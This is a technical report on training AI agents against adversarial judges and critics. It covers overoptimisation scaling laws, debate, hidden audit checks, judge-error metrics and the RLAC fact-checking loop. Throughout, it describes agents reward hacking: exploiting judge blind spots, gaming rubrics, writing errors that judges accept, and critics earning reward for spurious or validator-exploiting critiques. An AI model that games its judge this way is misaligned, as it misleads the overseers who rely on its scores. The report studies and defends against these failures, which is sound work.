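# Training an AI Agent Against an Adversarial Judge: How It Raises Standards and How It Fails

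## What an adversarial judge is and why fixed judges stop working

Developers train a language model on open-ended work, such as essays, summaries or biographies, by having it attempt a task many times and rewarding the better attempts. Another model often judges which attempts are better. That judge makes mistakes, and over long training the model being trained tends to find them. Adversarial training tries to deal with this by adding an opponent, a model that is rewarded for finding fault with the work and usually keeps learning as the work improves. Developers hope the standard will become harder to meet over time.

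In this report, the *agent* is the main model being trained, also called the policy, the generator or the prover in some papers. The *judge* is whatever gives the verdict or score that the agent's reward is based on. A *critic* is a model rewarded for finding faults in the agent's work or arguing that they exist. The critic can also be the judge, but in some designs it only argues and something else decides.

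For example, *RLAC* (2025), a paper on training with an adversarial critic, trains an agent to write short biographies of well-known people. It scores them by FactScore, the share of a text's separate factual claims that Wikipedia supports. Before this training, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B scored 0.653 on eight-sentence biographies, with about 22 correct claims and 12 false ones in each. Checking every claim after every attempt is slow and expensive.

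### How a judge's score trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. The agent receives a prompt, such as "write an eight-sentence biography of Michael Jackson", and writes several versions. The judge scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make text like the high-scoring versions more probable and text like the low-scoring ones less so. The scores are the loop's only information about what makes a good biography, so if the judge tends to favour confident dates, the agent will include more of them over thousands of rounds, whether or not they are right.

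Judges come in several kinds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of biographies, and a *reward model* learns to score each text so that the scores predict their choices. The usual assumption is that a person prefers text A to text B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the reward model's score. If the scores are equal, each text is equally likely to be preferred, and if A scores two points higher, it wins about 88 per cent of the time. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward in place of people. This is cheaper, but the reward then also carries that model's blind spots (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program, such as a test suite for code or a checker for the final answer to a sum. A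 program can count a biography's eight sentences much more easily than it can tell whether they give a fair account of a life.

*Reward hacking* means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by doing the intended task better. One way to measure it is the *judge–truth gap*, the share of work the judge accepts minus the share that is correct. If a judge accepts 90 of 100 biographies and only 70 are correct, the gap is 20 points. RLVR has this problem too. Wang and colleagues note that a checker that looks only at final answers rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as a sound derivation.

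### Why a fixed judge fails

A *fixed* judge stays the same while the agent trains. It fails in two ways, one more damaging than the other.

Selection alone explains some of the gap between the judge's score and true quality. If the score is true quality plus an independent error, the biography with the highest score tends to be good, but the judge also tends to have overrated it. Under simple assumptions about the two distributions, the real share of the apparent gain is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If quality and error vary equally, half the gain is real. This effect shrinks the gain but never reverses it, because a higher score still means better work on average.

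True quality declines because the agent's biographies drift away from the ones the judge learned from. Those were mostly written by the untrained agent, and among them longer biographies may really have been better. Training pushes the agent to write longer and longer biographies, until they are unlike anything the judge has seen and extra length adds only padding or invented detail, but the judge still rewards it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use answer length as their example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and expect this kind of drift to be the main reason true quality eventually falls.

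Their study, done at OpenAI with GPT-3 series models, is the classic measurement of the effect. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised agents against the small models and tracked how the large model's score changed.

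In the experiments, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measured how far each agent had moved from the starting model, so that runs could be compared. To calculate it, each text the trained agent writes is scored by the natural logarithm of its probability under the trained agent divided by its probability under the starting model, and the scores are averaged. A divergence of zero means nothing has changed. A divergence of 10 means the agent's texts are typically about 22,000 times more probable under the trained agent than under the starting model. The curves use d, the square root of this divergence.

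The simplest way to optimise against a judge changes no weights at all. In best-of-N selection the agent writes N biographies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The divergence is then log N − (N − 1)/N, and Gao and colleagues found that true reward, counted from zero at the start, follows

R(d) = d(a − bd).

The constant a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b how fast the judge becomes less reliable. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, true reward is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and falls back to 1.6 at d = 8. At d = 10 it is zero, the level of the untrained agent, and beyond that the output is worse than the untrained agent's. (These values of a and b are only meant to keep the arithmetic simple. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-N would take some 200 billion samples; the longest run in the study used 60,000, or d of about 3.2.) The small judge's score keeps climbing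 roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only that score won't see that true reward has peaked.

For reinforcement learning the fitted curve is

R(d) = d(a − b log d).

This curve falls off more slowly. It peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is always about 2.7 times as far out. The constants have to be fitted separately for each method. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, for example, true reward peaks at 3.1 when d is about 10 and returns to zero when d is about 28. Reinforcement learning also needs far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same quality, so equal values of d do not mean equal amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

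Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more data helped too, though judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger agent performed better at the start and gained less, but it exploited the judge to about the same extent. The standard safeguard, a penalty that subtracts some multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, did not improve the true reward available at a given distance. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. The authors say this finding may depend on the training settings, but it makes sense if the penalty keeps the agent near the region where the judge is reliable without enlarging that region.

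Dropping the separate reward model doesn't help much either. Direct alignment methods train the agent directly on preference pairs, with the judge only implicit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also describes these methods, using GPT-4's comparisons as a proxy for true quality. The curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

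In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove, for a simplified model, that the best attainable gain from optimising against a fixed judge grows only as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the judge and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Past a certain point, more optimisation adds nothing without more data, and more data helps very slowly. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth and M ran from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √log M by about 40 per cent. The predicted form fitted the peak rewards closely (R² of 0.97 or more with clean labels, slightly less with noisy ones), although plain log M did about as well for the smallest judges.

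The proof assumes that the pairs for comparison are chosen in advance, without knowledge of which texts are good or which prompts will come up. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an adversarial judge that collects new comparisons on the agent's latest work, at the points where it seems to be going wrong. The paper leaves such adaptive collection to future work. The bound describes how little a fixed body of judgments can support, but how much better an adaptive one could do remains an open question.

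All of these curves use a large reward model as the measure of true quality. Its labels fully define what counts as good, whereas human raters sometimes approve work that only looks right. Gao and colleagues also thought their agents were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that stronger ones might break the pattern. The exact constants are now out of date, but the overall shape is still useful. True quality rises and then falls, and the judge's own score does not show the fall.

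### An opponent that adapts

If the judge fails because the agent has moved away from it, the obvious remedy is to update the judge too. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of splitting the distance d into k equal stages and training a new reward model at the start of each. If a and b stay the same and distances add up, the final true reward rises by b × d × log k. In the example above, with b = 0.3 and d of about 10, using four judges in succession would add 4.3 to a peak of 3.1. Retraining the judge doesn't change a, however, so the loss from ordinary selection of errors remains. Gao and colleagues also did not expect the gain to continue for large k.

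Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the judge, again with a large reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the agent's newest outputs, trained a new judge and trained the agent again. After one round, agents that had moved far from the starting model (a divergence above 200) scored below zero on true reward. By the fourth round, agents at that distance stayed above zero. Most of the improvement came by round three, and some overoptimisation persisted under every design they tried. Agents that had learned to exploit an early judge were hard to correct. Training each round from the original model, with all the preferences collected so far, worked best. The models were tiny by current standards (410 million parameters for the agent), so larger models may need a different number of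 rounds.

Retraining of this kind corrects the judge only on whatever the agent happens to have produced. An adversarial critic actively searches for faults, because its reward depends on finding them. *RLAC* points out that a biography is fully correct only if it passes every relevant check, which is the same as passing the check it is most likely to fail. If a critic can pick out that check, the others don't need to be run. The agent learns to maximise the chance that the work passes the check the critic selects, and the critic learns to minimise it. The equivalence holds only if the critic does find the worst fault. A weak critic lets bad work through, and the agent is rewarded for it.

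The same experiments give some evidence that adapting matters. When trained against ArmoRM, a fixed reward model, the Qwen3-8B agent moved steadily away from its starting point, but its FactScore rose only from 0.653 to 0.723 on eight-sentence biographies and fell from 0.696 to 0.654 on four-sentence ones. Training against the adapting critic raised the eight-sentence score to 0.889. The paper calls the ArmoRM result reward hacking. That may be premature, because ArmoRM is a general-purpose judge that was not fitted to factual accuracy in biographies, and some of the shortfall probably existed before the agent drifted.

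A fairer comparison keeps the critic but stops training it. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the agent facing a frozen critic ended with a FactScore of 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 it reached against the adapting one. But it did so by writing less. Correct claims per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8, whereas they rose to 21.6 with the adapting critic. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the developer wants full biographies or merely safe ones. A clearer sign of failure is that, after a few rounds, about 81 per cent of the claims the frozen critic flagged were true. The adapting critic also got worse, but more slowly, with the figure reaching about 60 per cent by round 16.

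A weakness of adaptation is that two models learning from each other can settle on the same mistake. Wang and colleagues describe judges and agents that stabilise shared blind spots rather than removing them. If neither the judge nor the agent can tell that a university never existed, competition between them will not expose the error. The judge therefore needs an *anchor* to the intended standard, which is a source of truth outside the training loop, such as a reference work, a set of known answers or human verdicts.

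### Four arrangements

"Adversarial judge" covers several designs that differ in which models learn and what earns them reward.

| Arrangement | Models that learn | What the opponent earns reward for | What the agent earns reward for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-finding critic with a validator | Agent and critic | Naming a fault that the validator confirms | Work in which the named fault proves absent |
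| Discriminator | Agent and discriminator | Telling the agent's work from reference work | Work that passes for reference work |
| Co-trained verifier | Agent and verifier | Predicting correctly whether the work is right | A high score from the verifier, sometimes combined with a match to the known answer |
| Opposing critic before a fixed judge | Agent and critic | A verdict against the agent | A verdict in the agent's favour |

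A *validator* is an outside check that settles whether a claimed fault is real. In the biography task, the critic might point to the statement that Jackson was born in 1959. The validator looks up the date and finds 1958, so the critic receives 1 and the agent 0. If the date had been right, the critic would have received 0 and the agent 1. This design is attractive because the critic gains nothing from persuasive writing, but it works only for faults that can be checked by looking something up or running code.

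A discriminator learns to tell the agent's biographies from a collection by good human writers, so it doesn't need a list of faults. The agent earns reward when the discriminator classifies its biography as human-written. The human biographies set the standard, but the discriminator may learn to separate the two groups by something trivial, such as how often certain phrases appear, and miss false dates.

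The verifier is the least adversarial of the four. It learns from cases with known answers to predict whether a piece of work is correct, and its training rewards recognising a sound biography as much as catching a bad one. Joint training keeps it up to date, because it learns from the agent's current errors rather than old ones.

Adding an opposing critic does not change the judge. The critic points out faults the judge would otherwise miss, for instance that the third and seventh sentences of a response contradict each other. Because the critic's reward depends on the judge's verdict, it also gains from a *spurious critique*, a criticism that persuades the judge even though the fault is absent or immaterial. Everything said above about fixed judges still applies, and two models can now gain reward from the judge's errors.

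### Where the idea came from

The discriminator is the oldest of these designs. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network to produce images and a second to distinguish them from real ones, and compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. The second network, D, outputs the probability that an image is real. It learns to maximise the average of log D(x) over real images plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones, while the generator learns to minimise the same quantity. In theory, if both networks have unlimited capacity and D reaches its optimum at every step, the generated images eventually match the real distribution and D outputs ½ for every image. In practice, the two had to learn in step, because a generator that trained too long against an outdated discriminator could collapse into producing the same few images.

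Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied this to agents that act. Their discriminator compared an agent's moves with an expert's, and the agent learned from the discriminator's output without ever receiving the task's true reward. Training alternated between updating the discriminator and updating the agent. Across nine simulated control tasks, the method usually beat the alternatives, and on the harder physics simulations it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of expert performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert.

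*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a reward model that was updated during training but was not an opponent to the agent. People compared video clips, one or two seconds long, of the agent playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots. The reward model learned from their choices while the agent learned from the reward model. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of the agent's activity. Collecting comparisons of the agent's current behaviour throughout training kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

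The idea of an opposing critic goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed that two agents argue before a human judge in a zero-sum game. Debate was meant for tasks too complicated for a person to assess unaided. By analogy with complexity theory, a judge limited to quick computation could settle a much larger class of problems by hearing an ideal debate than by inspecting an answer directly. The weak point of this result is that it assumes both agents play optimally. In a first toy experiment, agents revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to convince an image classifier which digit it was. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. Google DeepMind has since run a debate experiment with language models.

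It is hard to establish how widely AI companies now use such methods. In the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and GPT-3 who now heads the company SSI, why there were no public proposals for training language models through self-play, in which agents learn by competing with each other. Sutskever answered that older self-play was too narrow, good mainly for skills like negotiation and strategy, but that self-play was now used in debate, prover–verifier training and language-model judges "incentivized to find mistakes in your work". He called this a related adversarial setup "that people are doing, I believe", but named no company and gave no results.

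## Defining the standard and setting up a hidden check on the judge

All four arrangements need a standard independent of the judge. Before training starts, the developer has to decide what counts as good work and which outside fact would show that the judge's verdicts no longer match that standard.

### Writing the standard down

"A good eight-sentence biography" is too vague to check, so a developer might break it into four requirements: the text has eight sentences, Wikipedia supports each claim, the main events of the person's life are covered, and the text reads well. The first two are easy to check, but coverage and style need a reader's judgment.

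If the standard leaves something out, that part of the work can get worse without anyone noticing. In the *RLAC* experiments, the agent facing a frozen critic raised its FactScore while writing fewer correct claims, a decline that FactScore alone would not have revealed. *DecoEvo*, a method that rewrites an agent's instructions and its scoring rubric together, starts from the problem that once an agent does well on a rubric's criteria, its score carries no information about the criteria that are missing. But if the developer picks the new rubric by how well the current agent scores on it, the apparent progress may come from an easier rubric.

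The judge's verdict and the outside fact used to check it must also be about the same thing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts on maths solutions with an answer key. They had the judge ignore the quality of the reasoning and rule only on the final answer, which is all an answer key can check. A judge that also marked down bad reasoning would have disagreed with the key about some correct answers, and those disagreements would have looked like the judge's mistakes.

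The choice of standard can change the results a great deal. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 code changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed a benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. The agents had one attempt each and no chance to revise, so this doesn't show that they couldn't have met the maintainers' standard. But a developer who wants code that maintainers will accept can't assume that passing the tests is enough.

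### Choosing an anchor

Six kinds of anchor are in common use.

| Anchor | Cost | What it covers | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | High to write, almost nothing to use | Questions with one short answer | Faulty questions or answers; credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning |
| Executable tests | Moderate to write, usually cheap to run | Code and other work a program can run | Too strict, so correct work fails; too thin, so incomplete work passes |
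| Looked-up facts | Low per claim, but a text has many claims | Separate factual claims | Copying errors; missing or outdated entries; no information about balance or relevance |
| Human demonstrations | High to commission, low if they already exist | Most tasks that people do | Some examples are poor; good work may not resemble them |
| Expert grades | High for every new piece of work | Most work that an expert can assess | Experts disagree, and persuasive work can mislead them |
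| Stronger judge | Low to moderate | Anything a model can read | It may share the weaker judge's errors, or reject too much |

Even carefully made anchors can contain many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, but a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 per cent of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

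Executable tests are no safer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public coding tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found 249 broken, while a parallel review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. Some tests failed correct code because they required details that the prompt never mentioned, and others checked too little and passed incomplete code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4 per cent of the problems audited in that older benchmark had tests that failed correct code. OpenAI had picked problems that models often got wrong, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

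In an audit, overly strict tests make the agent look worse than it is and the judge look too lenient. Tests that check too little make bad work look good, which hides the judge's mistakes.

Errors in looked-up facts are usually more mundane. In *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading*, the newsletter The Agentic Analyst reports that, by its own count, 2.2 per cent of the published answers in one benchmark of financial figures were wrong, mainly through slips such as transposed digits or a decimal comma read as a decimal point. Anyone who has copied numbers from company filings will recognise these errors. Reference works also have gaps, so a lookup will count a true claim as unsupported if Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

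METR's study provides a rare measurement of how noisy demonstrations and expert grades are. Maintainers reviewed a mix of AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes. On average they rated these as about 90 per cent of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. It is unclear how much of the disagreement came from poor demonstrations and how much from inconsistent grading. To adjust for it, METR treated a 68 per cent acceptance rate as a score of 100, so an agent with a 34 per cent acceptance rate scores 50.

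A stronger judge is the most convenient anchor but also the least independent. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had several models judge a small model's answers to hard maths problems without seeing the answer key. The cheap judge, gpt-4o-mini, accepted 42 per cent of the wrong answers, while two stronger judges accepted 5 to 9 per cent. One of the stronger judges, gpt-4.1, rejected 46 per cent of all answers although only 39 per cent were wrong, so it also rejected some correct ones.

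Those answers came from a model that had never trained against a judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter agent that had trained on its own verdicts. A 14-billion-parameter judge from the same model family still accepted 77 per cent of its wrong answers. Even when three judges from different families all had to accept an answer, 55 per cent of the wrong ones passed. Zhou's judges were weaker than the best ones in the other study, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a stronger judge may be a reasonable check at the start of training and a poor one later, after the agent has learned to write errors that models in general accept.

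### Why one anchor stays out of training

A developer with a good anchor will want to train on it, and holding it back can limit the agent's performance. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an agent and its judge revise their own instructions during a task without access to the true scores. This raised the success rate on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office-workflow tasks, from 22.3 to 37.0 per cent. A comparison system with access to the benchmark's scores reached 42.6 per cent. Some of that advantage may come from choosing outputs by the same scores that later graded them, but some is probably a real improvement.

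Once an anchor has shaped the judge, though, it can't provide independent evidence about the judge. If a developer corrects a judge until it agrees with 200 expert grades, its agreement on those cases is guaranteed and doesn't show how well it grades other work. *Reward Engine* (2026) includes a proof that makes this problem precise. Its rule for repairing a judge accepts a change only if the judge gets at least one more reference case right and loses none it already had right, so progress on those cases can never reverse. But the rule preserves agreement with wrong labels as well as right ones, and it guarantees nothing about cases that nobody generated. The paper's remedy is to test the finished judge on held-out cases with independent labels.

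Statistics computed from the judge's own verdicts can't reveal its errors either. Rajput and colleagues ran a loop in which a 7-billion-parameter model answered school maths problems and gpt-4o-mini accepted or rejected each answer. A teacher model replaced the rejected answers, and the small model then trained on the replacements. About 3 per cent of the answers that reached users in each round were wrong according to the judge, but the answer key put the figure between 14 and 32 per cent. This was a single run, and the small model got worse because the fine-tuning harmed it, not because it learned to exploit the judge. Even so, a developer watching the judge's figures would have missed the decline.

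A *hidden check* is an anchor that the developer uses only for auditing. The judge never sees it, the agent earns no reward from it, and the developer doesn't use it to choose which version of either model to keep. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) followed this rule in a system that evolves agents and judges together, splitting each dataset into training, validation and test cases. The model that edits the agents could look at results on the training cases. The validation cases determined which agents survived and when a new judge replaced the old one. Nobody used the test cases until the search was over. The validation cases were also an anchor, but they affected selection, so only the test cases could serve as a hidden check.

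Their rule for replacing a judge also guards against luck. They ranked each candidate by a cautious estimate of its accuracy on the anchor, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution. A judge that gets 8 of 10 cases right scores about 0.53, while one that gets 80 of 100 right scores about 0.73, so a short run of good verdicts isn't enough to replace the current judge. In a plain-language account of the system, Iacob and colleagues concede that a fixed anchor stops the standard from drifting but also ties the judge to whatever the anchor can measure.

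### Measuring the judge

To audit the judge, the developer runs it on answers whose correctness the hidden check can settle, and sorts them into four groups:

- true positives (TP), correct answers that the judge accepts
- false negatives (FN), correct answers that it rejects
- false positives (FP), wrong answers that it accepts
- true negatives (TN), wrong answers that it rejects.

With N answers in total, the main measures are:

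pass rate = (TP + FP) / N

accuracy = (TP + FN) / N

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

judge–truth gap = pass rate − accuracy = (FP − FN) / N

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Accuracy here means the share of the agent's answers that are correct. The last measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling MCC.

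Here is an invented audit of 1,000 answers early in training and another 1,000 later on.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted (TP) | 540 | 530 |
| Correct, rejected (FN) | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong, accepted (FP) | 80 | 360 |
| Wrong, rejected (TN) | 320 | 90 |
| Pass rate | 62% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 80% |
| Judge–truth gap | 2 points | 34 points |
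| MCC | 0.71 | 0.26 |

The agent gets 50 more answers wrong than before, and the judge now accepts four out of five of the agent's wrong answers. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward still rises from 0.62 to 0.89, so the run looks very successful on a chart of reward alone.

Zhou splits the gap into two parts. If a is accuracy and FNR is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, then

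gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR,

where FPR is the false-positive rate. In the later audit this gives 0.45 × 0.80 − 0.55 × 0.036, or 0.34. Because FPR can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time can open up a gap of at most 5 points, while one that is right 20 per cent of the time has room for 80. Zhou's self-play experiment, with accuracy of about 20 per cent, produced a gap of 74 points.

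None of these measures is safe to use alone. A judge that accepts 60 per cent of answers at random, when 60 per cent are correct, has a gap of zero and an MCC of zero. The gap can also be negative, for instance if an opposing critic persuades the judge to reject good work. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC partly because it reflects errors in both directions.

But MCC can also fall when the judge hasn't changed. The early judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. If the agent improves until 95 per cent of its answers are correct, and the judge's error rates stay the same, MCC drops from 0.71 to about 0.45 because so few wrong answers are left for the judge to catch.

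The false-positive rate has a similar problem, because better agents make subtler mistakes. Rajput and colleagues kept the judge fixed and varied the size of the model it was judging, without training any model against the judge. The judge accepted 12 per cent of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55 per cent of those from a model with 14 billion. We should therefore expect this rate to rise somewhat as an agent improves, even if it isn't exploiting anything. The four raw counts make these cases much easier to tell apart, so an audit should report them too.

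### Building the check

Before training, the developer randomly sets aside prompts from the same pool as the training prompts and removes near-duplicates of them from the training set. At each audit, the current agent writes new answers to the reserved prompts instead of reusing stored ones, because judges tend to fail on work unlike anything they have seen. Iacob and colleagues found a similar problem in AI reviewers of scientific papers, which accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human ones, a difference that an audit on human papers alone would not have revealed.

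When grading requires experts, they can grade a sample. In the later audit above, they might read 100 of the 890 accepted answers and find 40 of them wrong, which implies about 356 false positives in all. They also need to read some rejected answers, or the audit will miss good work that the judge rejected.

The labels should come from a source independent of the judge. Zhou used the solutions published with the test problems and kept them out of every prompt. Errors in the labels matter more as the agent improves. If the answer key wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct answers and the agent is right 95 per cent of the time, nearly half the answers it rejects are correct. It's worth having someone reread the answers that the judge accepts and the key rejects.

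Changing only one thing at a time also helps. Rajput and colleagues kept the judge's model, prompt and sampling settings the same throughout, so any change in its verdicts had to come from the agent's answers. If the judge learns, the developer can save older copies and run them on the same answers as the new one. Similarly, Lin and colleagues compare a proposed judge with the current one on identical outputs before adopting it.

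The number of answers an audit needs depends on the size of the problem the developer wants to detect. Zhou used 128 questions for most of the repeated measurements and the full set of 1,319 for the main result. With the early figures above, the 95 per cent interval for the gap is about 2 points either way in an audit of 1,000 answers and about 6 in an audit of 128. The smaller audit would easily detect a gap of 34 points but couldn't distinguish a gap of 2 from zero.

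Estimating the false-positive rate takes more data because it depends only on the wrong answers. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time will produce about six wrong answers in 128 attempts. Sampling the same question many times helps less than it seems to, since some questions are harder than others. For example, eight attempts at each of 125 questions make 1,000 answers, but if the correlation within a question is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 220 independent ones. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that treating attempts at the same question as independent made their statistics overconfident.

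A hidden check also becomes less reliable with use, because it influences the agent a little each time the developer changes the training or decides when to stop based on an audit. A second set, left unused until the end, gives a final measurement without that influence.

### When few answers can be checked

Much open-ended work has no answer key, and experts are expensive. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback from real users as the gold standard for such applications, but this feedback is often scarce in early projects and too slow to guide training.

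The developer can rehearse on a task that has known answers, such as maths problems, using the same kind of agent, judge and training method but withholding the answers from the judge. Rajput and colleagues call this a wind tunnel, and the experiment by Kenton and colleagues has the same design. It is uncertain how well the results carry over to tasks without clear answers. Rajput and colleagues did not test such a task, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges will find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer. A maths rehearsal is therefore better at warning that a judge will fail on essays than at showing that it will succeed.

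Sometimes a related task has labels when the main one doesn't. There is no benchmark for whether a new scientific paper is good, but thousands of past papers have accept or reject decisions. Iacob and colleagues used such decisions to anchor the AI reviewer, which then judged the AI writer.

A judge can also be built from very few labelled cases. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reference set of ten items. Its judge is a scoring metric made of small detectors, each for one kind of fault. A search favours combinations of detectors that agree with the ten items and with the consensus on unlabelled outputs. Meanwhile, the agent revises its own skills to score better on the metric. The researchers audit the metric against a separate anchor held out from it.

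They tested this on writing code, querying company databases and writing reports. The agent improved by 88 to 110 per cent as much as it did when the same process used the true answers, or the best available rubric where there were none. When the researchers removed the safeguards that tied the metric to its anchor, the metric collapsed into a detector that no longer distinguished anything useful. On the report task, the agent developed skills that gamed the rubric. An independent judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed it. Another AI judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77 per cent of the pairs where it had a preference.

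Ten items are very few for this kind of search. A metric that is right 80 per cent of the time has about an 11 per cent chance of matching all ten, so among 100 such metrics about 11 would look perfect. The held-out anchor shows whether the search has found a good metric or one that matched by chance. The results for code and database queries are more convincing than the result for reports, where the evidence of improvement still comes from an AI judge.

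## Rewarding a critic for faults that can be checked

Once the standard and the hidden check are ready, the developer can choose an opponent. Where the task allows it, a good choice is a critic rewarded only when a validator confirms the fault it names. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) points out that without a validator, the critic may produce spurious critiques. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), the source of the biography experiments above, develops the version with a validator in detail.

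The simplest alternative is to check everything. A four-sentence biography contains about 17 separate claims and an eight-sentence one about 30, so the work grows with length. Splitting a text into claims also distorts the score. A sentence describing Aaron Kwok as a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor can produce six overlapping claims (that he is a singer, that he is a Hong Kong singer, and so on), so one mistake about him could count several times. Nobody can check everything a program does, because most programs accept an endless variety of inputs.

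### From every requirement to the worst one

Let s be the prompt, a the agent's text and C(s) the set of requirements that the text should meet. For each requirement c, R(s, a, c) is 1 if the text meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The text is fully correct only if every R is 1, so the agent should maximise the expected value of the product

∏ R(s, a, c), taken over every c in C(s).

A single failure makes this product 0. Since each R is either 0 or 1, the product always equals the smallest of them:

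∏ R(s, a, c) = min R(s, a, c).

That doesn't save any work yet, because finding the smallest value still means checking every requirement. RLAC leaves the search to the critic, so the objective becomes

max over agents, min over critics, of the expected value of R(s, a, c),

where c is now the critic's choice. If the critic names a failed requirement whenever there is one, this is the same as the original objective.

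Suppose a biography makes ten claims and one is false. A check on a random claim catches the false one 10 per cent of the time, so the agent's expected reward is 0.9. This is also the share of its claims that are true, so random checks train the agent to raise that share. If a critic finds the false claim 70 per cent of the time, the expected reward falls to 0.3. A perfect critic would reduce it to 0, which is the right score if every claim has to be true. Correcting the false claim takes one lookup in either case, but it gains the agent 0.1 under random checking and 0.7 under the 70 per cent critic.

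One of the three assumptions behind the equivalence is that the critic is close to optimal. It matters which faults the critic misses, as well as how many. If it is good at spotting wrong dates but never flags an invented award, the agent can invent awards and still earn full reward.

The validator also has to be right. In practice R is the validator's verdict, so the critic earns reward for anything the validator rejects, including true claims that Wikipedia omits. If 30 claims are all true and Wikipedia lacks one of them, a random check will pick that one about 3 per cent of the time. A trained critic might learn to find it much more often, because it gets the same reward for exploiting the validator's errors as for finding real ones. The agent would then learn to leave out true but obscure facts.

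Finally, the requirements have to cover the whole standard. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a stronger verifier didn't prevent reward hacking when the rubric, the written list of criteria used in training, left out important kinds of failure. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained agent, while judges without it preferred the original model. The agent had improved mostly on criteria about whether something is present, such as completeness.

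### The training loop

For biographies, each round of RLAC goes as follows.

1. The agent writes ten biographies of each person in the training set.
2. The critic reads each biography and proposes four faults. For each one it gives a reason, the number of the sentence and the wrong claim in at most eight words.
3. The validator checks that the sentence really makes that claim, then looks the claim up in Wikipedia.
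4. The agent trains on pairs of biographies of the same person, one that passed and one that failed.
5. The critic trains on pairs of accusations about the same biography, one that the validator confirmed and one that it rejected.

The first half of step 3 prevents the critic from making up a false claim, attributing it to the biography and collecting the reward for finding it.

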